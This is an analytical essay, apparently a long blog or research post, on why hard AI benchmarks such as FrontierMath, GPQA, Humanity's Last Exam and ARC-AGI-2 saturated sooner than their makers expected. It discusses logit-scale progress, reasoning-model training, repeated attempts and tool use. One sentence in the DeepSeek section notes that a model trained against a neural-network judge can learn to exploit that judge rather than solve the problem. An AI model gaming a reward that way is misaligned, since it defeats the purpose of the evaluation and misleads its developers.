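These rates are rough, because two of the benchmarks changed their questions along the way and wrong answer keys distort scores near the top. But the differences between the rates are too large to come from these problems, and they aren't clearly related to the launch scores. ARC-AGI-2 started lower than Humanity's Last Exam and rose three times as fast. GPQA started at 39%, far above the others, and still lasted one to two years.

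The time models take to reach 80% on a benchmark depends far more on their pace of progress than on their starting score. Going from 2% to 80% is a gain of 5.3 logits, which takes about two years and five months at the pace of Humanity's Last Exam and about nine months at the pace of ARC-AGI-2. Starting at 0.5% instead of 2% adds only 1.4 logits, or roughly eight months at 2 logits a year, so makers gain rather little time by working to lower the launch score by a point or two.

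The maker usually can't measure how low the starting point is, either. A model that solves none of 300 problems appears as zero on the launch chart, but its true rate could be as high as 1%, or it could be one in a million. These rates differ by more than 9 on the logit scale, which is four or five years of progress at 2 logits a year.

Real tests contain questions of varying difficulty, which changes the curve a good deal. Suppose half the questions are like those in the example and the other half are 4 logits harder. The launch score is then 1% instead of 2%. On 300 questions, that is about three right answers instead of six, a difference that chance alone could produce. But after three years the score on the mixed test is 51% instead of 89%, and it doesn't reach 90% until the fifth year. Two tests that look the same at launch can therefore differ by two years in how long they stay useful.

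*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that a 10-point gain at one stage need not represent the same progress as a 10-point gain later, because the designer may have included many tasks of similar difficulty. Filtering out questions that current models can answer tends to create such a cluster at the lower end of the benchmark's difficulty range. It removes the questions that would have registered early progress and leaves many that are slightly too hard for current models.

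A launch score near zero is therefore weak evidence about how long a test will last. This helps explain why fast rises surprised people, but not why scores rose so fast. The logit of the score rose two to three times as fast on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath's fourth tier as on Humanity's Last Exam, so the S-curve alone cannot account for the rises on those two tests.

### Human difficulty as a yardstick

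Benchmark makers can get an independent measure of difficulty by looking at how people do on the questions. They have used the number of hours an expert needs, and whether skilled people from outside the field fail. ARC-AGI-2's designers instead looked for puzzles that ordinary people could solve and models couldn't.

The hours an expert spends on a problem include different kinds of effort. A mathematician who spends a day on a problem may use the morning to learn an unfamiliar area and find the right theorem, then lose some of the afternoon to a calculation and its mistakes. Models save time on nearly all of this, because the theorem was in their training data and they calculate quickly. They may not be able to shorten the invention of a new idea, and the total number of hours doesn't show how much of the work that was. A problem could take a day because it needs one original insight, or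 because it needs eight hours of routine work in an obscure field.

Failure by outsiders is an even less reliable guide. On GPQA, PhD-level experts score almost twice as high as skilled non-experts with web access. The gap shows that the questions need training in a particular field, which is what the makers wanted for their oversight experiments. But a chemist fails a physics question mostly for lack of time to train in both subjects, and a language model, which learns from text in every field, doesn't have that limit. Models therefore have their greatest advantage over any single person on questions that only a specialist can answer.

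The questions in Humanity's Last Exam usually require either graduate-level expertise or very specific knowledge, such as historical details, trivia or local customs. Nobody could be an expert in all its subjects, but that is due as much to people specializing in their careers as to the difficulty of the questions.

Short answers help models too. In mathematics, answers suited to automatic grading are usually numbers. Suppose a problem asks how many arrangements of a certain type exist for 100 objects. A mathematician would find a formula, prove it and put in 100. Someone else could write a program to count the arrangements for one to eight objects, spot a pattern and extend it to 100. Both would get the same mark, even though the second person skipped the proof, which may have taken most of the mathematician's time.

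Epoch AI asked its contributors for problems that resist guessing, but contributors have said the problems vary widely in how well they do so. Elliot Glazer's remark that models solved most of the hardest problems using heuristic shortcuts is consistent with that.

Multiple-choice questions also allow shortcuts, because writers have to invent the wrong options and the true one may stand out. shash42 describes work in which a simple classifier that saw only the answer options still picked out many correct answers on popular multiple-choice benchmarks. At least half the questions on MMMU Pro, a test meant to require looking at images, could be answered without the image. GPQA's makers used this kind of check to find and remove faulty questions before publication, which may be one reason GPQA lasted as long as it did. shash42 recommends their paper to anyone who writes benchmarks.

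Some mathematicians argue that many FrontierMath problems depend more on known techniques than on invention. A problem can look very hard because it involves advanced concepts from two or three fields, yet be fairly routine for someone who knows the relevant results. Contest setters have found it surprisingly hard to write creative problems whose answer is a single number, so a benchmark that requires such answers may contain more routine problems than its makers intended.

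OpenAI's own figures for o3-mini support this view. With a Python tool, the model solved 32% of all the problems at the first attempt and 28% of those in Tier 3, the research-level tier. The gap should have been much wider if the tiers matched what is hard for a model. In informal tests, the same model struggled with school competition problems that asked for a proof. But when Epoch AI ran o3-mini with a different setup, it did much better on Tier 1 than on the higher tiers, and only about a tenth of the solved problems in Glazer's tally came from Tier 3. The tiers did track difficulty for models, but probably less closely than for people. That would help to explain how scores reached 25% only six weeks after the launch, when the test had seemed almost entirely unsolved.

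ARC-AGI-2's puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and models gain nothing on them from breadth or from having read obscure papers. If choosing questions that people find hard had been the main reason models beat tests earlier than expected, ARC-AGI-2 should have lasted longer than the others, but its scores rose the fastest. Judging difficulty by human performance can therefore explain some of the misjudgement on FrontierMath and GPQA-style exams, but another cause must have affected tests of every type.

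### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025 Epoch AI measured human performance on FrontierMath by holding a competition at MIT for about forty subject experts and outstanding mathematics undergraduates. It split them into eight teams of four or five and gave each team four and a half hours for 23 problems. Participants could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. Epoch compared the teams with o4-mini at its medium setting, then the best system on the benchmark.

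The organisers wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, so they chose problems to suit the participants. Seven were "general" problems that a strong undergraduate could approach. The other 16 were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, the fields in which the experts had trained. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved, one for each general problem, and an extra point for each of the five categories in which they solved anything. The first three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and other participants received $150.

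The eight teams each solved between 13% and 26% of the 23 problems, with an average of 19%. The model solved five, or 22%. About 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team, including all five that the model solved. In preliminary tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five.

With only 23 problems, the standard error on the model's score is nearly 9 points, so the difference between 22% and 19% is too small to separate the model from the average team. But the model needed about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while the participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem alone.

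The 19% probably understates what people can do. None of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced fields, and more time might have helped them considerably. The 35% is too generous as a comparison, because it gives people something like eight attempts at each problem (pass@8) and the model only one. Epoch AI estimated human performance on these problems at 20 to 30%.

Converting this into a figure for the whole benchmark was difficult because research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath in February 2025. Weighting the results by tier raises the average team to about 30% and the combined teams to 52%. But the same weights give o4-mini 37%, when it had scored only 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that the competition's easier problems were unusually easy for their tiers, and it doubts that the adjustment is any good. It still settled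 on a human baseline between 30% and 50%, and expected models to be unambiguously above that by the end of the year.

OpenAI's 40.3% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 fell in the middle of the range, so this forecast slightly overestimated the pace of progress. When the benchmark launched in November 2024, a score under 2% looked far below what human experts could do. But a team of four or five strong mathematicians with a free afternoon and the internet would have solved only perhaps a third of the benchmark, mostly the easier problems. If Epoch AI had run the competition before the launch, readers would have known that a model could match a good team at 30% without solving much of the research-level material.

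The competition also shows how much the choice of problems affects a comparison between people and models. The organisers deliberately removed most of the models' advantage in breadth. Epoch AI thinks the models of the time were very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if breadth counts, because no one can keep up with all its topics, which range from number theory to differential geometry.

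### Leaving more headroom

If models soon answer questions that are barely too hard for them, a natural remedy is to write much harder ones. The basic reason, which Wei gives in *Successful language model evals*, is that GLUE and SuperGLUE saturated so fast that researchers could no longer use them to show large gains, and people stopped using them.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) summarises advice from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators. He considers a benchmark already obsolete if the best model scores 80% at launch, and says a good one should start between 0.1% and 10%. Press also recommends aiming for "−200%", meaning questions so hard that models three times better would still score zero.

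The benchmarks in the table above all launched within Press's range, and two went from under 7% to over 80% in about a year. GPQA launched far outside that range and outlasted both. Press is right to want low starting scores, because they leave room to measure progress, but they didn't guarantee that a benchmark would stay useful for long.

The "−200%" rule is more demanding, though perhaps less than it sounds. If "three times better" means that a model's odds of solving a question triple, the extra headroom is about 1.1 logits. That is around six months of progress at 2 logits a year, or two months at the pace of ARC-AGI-2. The maker also has to judge how far below zero a question lies. Scores can't show this, so the maker has to use some outside measure of difficulty, which has the problems already seen with hours of human work.

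shash42 thinks that a low launch score is the wrong target altogether. Makers should minimise the score that models reach once people have tried hard to raise it. In practice this means optimising the prompt and the surrounding software, or training a small model on similar tasks, before publication. If a few lines of prompting are enough to saturate a benchmark, it wasn't hard. The post credits Press with making a similar point in a less-read part of his own advice. This would have caught some weaknesses in advance, but a maker can only optimise the models that exist, so the remedy doesn't remove the anchor.

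Two coding benchmarks have tried to leave models room to improve by setting very large tasks. John Yang, who created SWE-bench with Carlos Jimenez, released one of them, ProgramBench, in 2026. A model must rebuild an existing program from scratch, without the internet, in any programming language. The graders test only how the finished program behaves. The 200 tasks range from small terminal tools to the database engine SQLite and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video between formats. Yang and his colleagues rated difficulty by counting lines of code and outside components, without looking at how models did.

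Every leading model scored 0% on ProgramBench at launch. About a week later, GPT-5.5 solved the first task, a program called cmatrix that draws an animation in the terminal. It is among the easiest of the 200 tasks, and solving it raised the top score to 0.5%. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview published that June, Yang recalled that people had called SWE-bench impossible and said he was now hearing the same about ProgramBench.

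Yang didn't share the doubt. He guessed that a model would reach 80% in "maybe a year" or a year and a half, and expected the last fifth of the tasks to take longer. Going from 0.5% to 80% in that time requires a gain of 4.5 to 6.7 logits a year, so his forecast assumes that ProgramBench scores will rise about as fast as those on FrontierMath's fourth tier and ARC-AGI-2, the benchmarks where scores rose fastest. Every model had just scored zero on his test, yet he expected it to be mostly solved by the end of 2027, whereas the SWE-bench paper had referred only to "the long term". It is too early to tell whether he has overcorrected.

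MirrorCode, the benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, also relies on larger programs to leave room for models to improve. Tom Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that the largest programs his team had definitely included were about 100,000 lines long, such as Pkl, a programming language that Apple released in 2024.

Models had saturated the early tasks before the release. The best systems could do nearly everything below the top level fairly reliably, and made substantial progress on the hardest tasks with up to a billion tokens. Adamczewski's best guess was that they would finish those too with more tokens.

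He thinks this is because the tasks specify exactly what the program has to do. The model can run the working copy to see what is still wrong with its own version, and it can keep doing this for far longer than its memory of the conversation would normally allow. A program of 16,000 lines may take an engineer weeks, but when each piece is checkable, the work becomes a long series of small steps that take persistence more than rare skill. A longer task takes a person proportionally more hours, but its difficulty for a model doesn't necessarily rise nearly as much.

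Benchmarks also lose headroom while they are being built, which can take six months for a large one. If the best model scores 2% on the sample questions at the start, a gain of 2.2 logits a year will bring it to about 6% by publication, which does little harm. A gain of 6.9 logits a year would bring it to about 39%. Burnham suggests publishing small benchmarks quickly as trials, and giving a sample task to a coding agent before building anything around it. He also said that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark on which models started at zero, and that makers now have to be cleverer and will sometimes be wrong.

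Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a version of their exam whose questions they plan to update regularly, so that researchers can switch to it once models reach the ceiling of the original.

A more radical answer is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI recommends aiming well above human expert ability, and it has done so with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of math problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can check. In his interview, Yang described Ofir Press's five-level scale for benchmarks. People can do the tasks on the first three levels. The fourth level, which includes ProgramBench, has tasks that people have done but that took them far longer, and the fifth has unsolved problems.

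Human failure is stronger evidence of difficulty here than it is for GPQA, because the people who failed were specialists who wanted the answer. It still doesn't show when AI will solve a problem, since the problem may have stayed open because it is deep or because few people worked on it. Such problems are also scarce. Each contributor has to write a program that verifies solutions, Burnham reviews every problem himself, and he finds that AI systems are not much help in thinking of new ones. Epoch AI concedes that such a collection may not produce a simple percentage score.

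## Reasoning models and more computation per answer

One cause of the underestimates, a change in the models themselves, could affect tests of every type. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. SWE-bench and GPQA were then almost a year old, and FrontierMath was published eight weeks later.

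### Training on answers that a program can check

OpenAI described o1's training only in outline, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe for a similar model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, giving its reasoning first and then a final answer in a set format. A program compared answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and ran the model's code on test cases. An attempt could earn one reward for a right answer and another for following the format, but none for the quality of its reasoning.

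The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared the attempts at the same problem. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 follow the format, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and it limits the size of each adjustment. DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, with 32 problems each time.

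If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem is therefore useful for training only if the model can already solve it occasionally. Weaker models produced few correct solutions to learn from, because their long chains of reasoning nearly always went wrong somewhere. Once a model solves some hard problems by luck, training makes it solve them more reliably, and it starts to solve harder ones.

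An attempt is more likely to end in the right answer if the model happens to recheck a step, or drops a failing approach and tries another. Training made these habits more common, which made the average response steadily longer even though DeepSeek did not reward length. The model also began to use the word "wait" much more often when it went back over its work. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

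DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge for this training, because a model trained at large scale can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of solving the problem. Checking against an exact answer is harder to exploit, but it limits the method to tasks that have one. The model did less well at writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. DeepSeek had to add several more training stages to fix these faults.

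Benchmark makers had chosen tasks with exact answers to make grading easier. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, uses "short and easily verifiable" answers so that they can be graded automatically. Almost any hard benchmark's grader, including SWE-bench's tests and ARC-AGI's grid comparison, could serve as the reward in DeepSeek's training procedure. A developer could train on similar problems with known answers, without the benchmark's own questions. A maker who insists on automatic grading therefore unintentionally picks the kind of task that this training improves most.

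Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives some evidence for this. Reasoning models far outperformed other models on a mock version of the AIME, but did little better on a creative-writing test or on GeoBench, where the model guesses a photo's location. However, they also did better on a test of open-ended answers, where one would expect little gain. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI compared showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Epoch AI's analysts point out that these results may exaggerate how much reasoning models help with real work, because benchmarks mostly consist of the closed, checkable tasks that suit reasoning models best.

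### How small errors add up

A long solution fails if any step that the rest depends on is wrong. If a solution has 20 such steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the model reaches the right answer with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 98% per step, the probability is about 67%, more than five times as high.

A model can gain those eight points without learning any new mathematics. If it makes a mistake in one step out of ten but notices and fixes four out of five mistakes, its error rate per step falls from 10% to 2%. DeepSeek's training encouraged this kind of checking.

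The effect depends on the length of the solution. With 5 steps, the same change raises the score from 59% to 90%. With 100 steps, it raises the score from almost 0% to 13%. A benchmark maker who tests the less reliable model on 100-step problems sees a score of zero and cannot tell from it that a modest improvement would let the model solve some of them.

The example assumes that all steps are equally reliable and that the model has found the right approach. On real problems, a model can also fail because it doesn't find the idea it needs, and checking its calculations won't supply one. Some steps are also more reliable than others. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, judged that o1 was much less likely to make mistakes on tasks whose intermediate steps were well represented in its training data. This would favour problems with long but fairly standard solutions over those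 that need an unfamiliar one.

### The jumps of late 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announces o1 and compares it with GPT-4o, the company's leading model until then. The table gives scores for a single attempt at each question. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
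| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics only | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry only | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The largest gain from GPT-4o to o1 was on the AIME, at about 3.3 logits. That is 20 months of progress at 2 logits a year, but o1 came only four months after GPT-4o. On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, the gain was 0.3 logits, though wrong answer keys may have limited scores that were already near the top.

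The GPQA results also suggest that o1 gained most where questions require calculation. GPT-4o was 20 points better at physics than at chemistry, and o1 improved on both, answering nearly all the physics questions correctly. Its smaller gain in biology, eight points, is weak evidence. The averages imply that only about a tenth of the questions are in biology, so the gain amounts to one or two more right answers.

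The o1 model raised GPQA's best score by more than all earlier models combined had in the ten months since the test's launch. Reasoning models can therefore explain much of why GPQA so quickly stopped being useful for ranking the leading models.

In December 2024 o3 raised the best scores again, including on FrontierMath, where it scored 25.2%. The models that scored under 2% at the benchmark's launch in November had included early versions of o1, so Epoch AI had already seen reasoning models fail its test. The gain of at least 2.8 logits in six weeks came from a stronger version of the same approach, and testing the first reasoning models hadn't shown how much better the next one would be.

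Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, after both announcements, so the arrival of reasoning models cannot have surprised their makers. On the exam, o1 scored 8.0%, while the best model without this training scored 4.6%. On the text-only questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini 13.4%, though Phan and colleagues had not used either model to filter the questions. Reasoning models were clearly ahead at launch, but their first versions left most of both tests unsolved. Only the speed of later improvement could have surprised the makers of these two benchmarks.

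### Better training or longer answers

Developers trained reasoning models differently from earlier models and let them use far more inference compute, the computation spent on producing an answer. Phan and colleagues found that every reasoning model they tested generated many more tokens than the other models to reach its higher score. To estimate how long a test will stay hard, a benchmark maker needs to know how much each change contributes, because developers can lengthen answers immediately, while better training takes time.

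OpenAI published two plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME, one against the computation used to train it and one against the computation it used to answer. Accuracy rises smoothly in both. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation by roughly the same factor. The two axes probably cover very different amounts of computation, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *o1 a technical primer*. A company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model once, but it cannot spend anything like that on each answer.

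The simplest way to use more computation on a problem is to have the model try it many times and take its most common answer. With 64 attempts per problem, o1's score on the AIME rose from 74.4% to 83.3%. When OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts per problem and used a trained scoring program to choose between them, o1 reached 93%. GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 attempts, because its most common answer to these problems was seldom the right one.

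Voting over many attempts also does little when the model lacks a fact, because the model tends to make the same mistake each time. On GPQA Diamond, voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

Training alone isn't enough either, because a model that has learned to work at length also needs a token limit that lets it. DeepSeek limited its model to 32,768 tokens per attempt for the first 8,200 steps of training, then doubled the limit. Answer length and accuracy both jumped at that point.

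Epoch AI tried to put the two contributions on one scale. It estimated how the scores of ordinary models rise with training computation, then used this to calculate how much more GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. The other comparisons gave a central estimate of around ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning models had probably cost less than 20% more to train.

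To split the gain, the analysts used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". They assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, so any improvement over 3.5 Sonnet without extended thinking would come from the training alone. The training and the extended thinking contributed about equally. Because the two gains multiply, a tenfold total would mean roughly a threefold gain from each.

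That split is only approximate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, so some of the "training" gain also comes from longer answers. Extended thinking then multiplied the output by another 10 to 20, and larger token limits tended to give larger gains. The assumption about how Anthropic built the model may also be wrong. Still, the GPT-4o votes and DeepSeek's longer limit support the same conclusion, that neither the training nor the extra tokens would have produced most of the jump without the other.

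With enough computation, a model can score higher than its ordinary answers would lead people to expect. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, with ten hours and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, but would have averaged only 156 if it had picked its submissions at random from the candidates it wrote. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, without a clever method for selecting submissions. No contestant gets 10,000 submissions, so the result is of little use for comparing the model with people, but it shows how much the same model's score can change with the computation and submissions it is allowed.

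A benchmark's launch score depends on how much computation the testers use. On the original ARC-AGI, o3 scored 76% with a lower computing budget and 88% with a higher one. If a benchmark maker tests models at an ordinary budget and a company later reports a score at a far higher one, the maker could have measured part of the increase at launch by using the larger budget.

### Repeated attempts as a forecast

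Repeated attempts can show which problems a slightly better model will probably solve most of the time. A model that fails a problem because it is unreliable will solve it on some other attempt, but more attempts won't help if the model never finds the right idea.

Epoch AI found both kinds of failure in school mathematics competitions. GPT-5 scored 69% on the hardest AIME problems, but it solved every one of them at least once in four attempts. Google's public Deep Think model failed in all ten attempts at each of two of the hardest problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although experimental models had solved problems as difficult as one of them in 2025.

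Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) applied the same idea to Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath. The test suits this method because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, which a model could rarely guess. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times and counted the problems it solved at least once, a measure called pass@N, where N is the number of attempts.

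| Attempts (N) | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of N added about one point less to GPT-5's pass@N than the doubling before it. Extrapolating this pattern gives one more gain of about half a point and then nothing, so Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. Earlier work on other benchmarks had suggested that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, so that each doubling adds the same amount and enough attempts would solve every problem.

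Epoch AI then added the results of every other run it had, including 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and 52 runs of various models from its own database. All the runs together solved 165 problems, or 57%. Of those problems, 140 were solved by at least two of the six groups of runs. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run did. ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 that no other system did.

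Epoch AI estimated the limit for all these systems together by adding up what further attempts might contribute. It allowed about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and another 6 for the rest, generously assuming that none of the new solutions would overlap. This gave a cap of 70%. It set aside another 10% of the problems as possibly faulty, which left 20% probably out of reach of the models of October 2025.

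The cap applied only to those models, so a later model could exceed it without showing that the cap was wrong. Epoch AI itself had projected that a model would score 70% in the first half of 2026, and it thought the study made this plausible because models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 40.3%, which was 11 points above the best single run at the time of the study but still well below 57%.

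GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026, so it could almost certainly solve far more than 70% of the lower tiers. In less than a year, the estimate of what models could solve no longer applied to the best ones.

Many of the unsolved problems may have had wrong answer keys, which would have made the cap look lower than it was. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems in October 2025, but its 2026 review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole benchmark. If the same share applied to these 290 problems, about 97 were faulty and 193 were sound. If the models solved none of the faulty problems, they would have solved 165 of the sound ones, or 85%, leaving only about 28 unsolved. The true share of sound problems solved is probably lower, since a model can sometimes match a wrong key, such as by taking the same shortcut as the problem's writer.

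Repeated attempts also cannot distinguish a problem that a model will never solve from one that it solves once in a thousand tries. Epoch AI acknowledged this with the example of a ten-step problem in which the model gets each step right half the time. The model solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

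To check for such problems, Epoch AI picked ten that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed, but that would happen 38% of the time even if GPT-5 had a one-in-1,024 chance of solving each problem on each attempt. As Epoch AI concluded, the check rules out a large number of problems that GPT-5 could solve in a hundred attempts, but there could still be many that it could solve in a thousand.

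A modest improvement would then make many of these problems much easier for models to solve. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 80%, the chance of solving the ten-step problem rises from 0.1% to 11%. At 90% per step, it reaches 35%. Current models' results are therefore a fair guide to what their immediate successors will do more reliably, but a poor guide to what later models will be unable to do. A benchmark maker who counts the problems that no model has solved in any attempt will tend to overestimate how many will stay unsolved.

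### Did progress speed up in 2024?

If reasoning models explain why benchmarks saturated early, progress should also have sped up across many tests when those models arrived. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

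METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Its growth sped up similarly, by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links both changes to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, but says only that they "roughly" coincide.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the link more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. The Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described all three best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

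The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that developers have not trained for such restricted conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. That matters less for hard benchmarks, because they mostly consist of the same kinds of task.

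The acceleration could roughly halve the time a test took to saturate. If a maker in 2023 had known the trend exactly and designed a test to saturate in four years at 8 points a year, it would have saturated in a little over two years at 15 points a year. That could roughly explain why FrontierMath took 22 months when Tao had expected "several years at least." The acceleration can't explain the fast rise in scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath's fourth tier, because both came out after it had begun.

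The evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence that reasoning models caused it. Epoch AI calculates that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In December 2024, o1 led the best non-reasoning model by 7.5 points, or about 15 months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. But developers then shifted their effort to reasoning models, so non-reasoning models may have improved slowly partly because developers worked on them less.

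The break in the index also came in April 2024, five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview. Non-reasoning models gained almost 7 points between April and October 2024, from GPT-4 Turbo to an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after gaining only about 1.4 points in the previous 13 months. The margins on these estimates are often four points or more either way, so the date could be off by several months. The break may also have come before o1-preview because developers were already using more reinforcement learning on models that didn't yet reason at length. A participant in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion, regards training on checkable rewards as the cleanest explanation for the break in METR's trend, and notes that DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm appeared in 2024. Epoch AI says that greater inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and models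 that produce reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months, so the data can't fully separate their effects.

Matheus Popst, in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that progress sped up but thinks the speedup may be temporary. He argues that developers could scale up the new methods quickly at first because they had been spending very little on them, even though the methods are much more expensive to scale. He also notes that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI was much help with researchers' coding, which counts against the idea that AI was already speeding up its own development.

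His argument about low starting points is sound as arithmetic. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training computation, and developers increase it tenfold each year while keeping the rest constant. After two years, reinforcement learning makes up half the total. Another tenfold increase would require more than five times the total computation, so its growth would have to slow to roughly the pace at which budgets grow.

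The index had not slowed by the middle of 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. If Popst is right, makers who expect their tests to saturate at the 2024 to 2026 pace will eventually overestimate progress, but nearly two years of results after o1 do not show when that will happen.

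## Code, web search and better scaffolds

Longer reasoning helped models even when they had only their own text to work with. Between 2023 and 2026 developers also used scaffolds, the software around a model, to let models run programs, search the web and try again after a failure. The model writes a request in a set format, such as a command to run. The scaffold carries it out, adds the output to the conversation and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget.

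Developers then began to train models for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* (April 2025) describes the company's first reasoning models that could combine all the tools in ChatGPT, including web search and Python. OpenAI trained them to reason about when and how to use each tool.

### What tools change

A model that can run code can test an answer before submitting it. Suppose a problem asks how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 100 contain no two consecutive numbers. There are about 10³⁰ subsets, far too many for a program to check one by one. But a short program can count the valid subsets for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 numbers, which gives 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. Each count after the second is the sum of the previous two, and continuing the pattern to 100 numbers gives 927,372,692,193,078,999,176. If the model had derived a wrong formula without code, the formula wouldn't match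 the small cases. The pattern isn't a proof, but an automatic grader checks only the final number.

That answer has 21 digits, so nobody would guess it. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who wrote problems for FrontierMath's Tier 4 recalls that every answer had to be an exact number of at least about 20 digits. The rule prevents lucky guesses, but a solver can still use a program to find a pattern in small cases. *Thinking Machines* (2025), an overview of mathematical reasoning in language models, describes FrontierMath's problems as impossible to solve by brute force or heuristic shortcuts. But by Elliot Glazer's account, most of the early Tier 3 solutions came from such shortcuts, so the design didn't fully succeed.

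A reliable check also makes repeated attempts more useful. A model that can test its answers has to be right only once, whereas voting over many attempts works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model finds the right formula 30% of the time and the small cases expose every wrong one, four tries give it a 76% chance of success (1 − 0.7⁴). Real checks are weaker, since a wrong formula can match the first few cases. They also can't help with a problem the model never solves. In 32 attempts at FrontierMath's lower tiers, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, so even perfect checking could not have raised its score on those attempts above 46%.

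In software, a model can write a script that reproduces the reported bug, edit the code, and run the script again. It can also run the project's existing tests to check whether the edit broke anything. SWE-bench grades patches with hidden tests, so a patch that passes the model's own script can still fail. The models in the original SWE-bench experiments wrote a patch from the files they received, without being able to run it.

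Web search makes up for gaps in what a model remembers. A model tends to learn a fact well if it appears often in the training text, and may miss one that appears in only a few documents. With search, a single page that states the fact is enough. This matters most for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which includes questions about obscure facts.

### Two scores for o3-mini on FrontierMath

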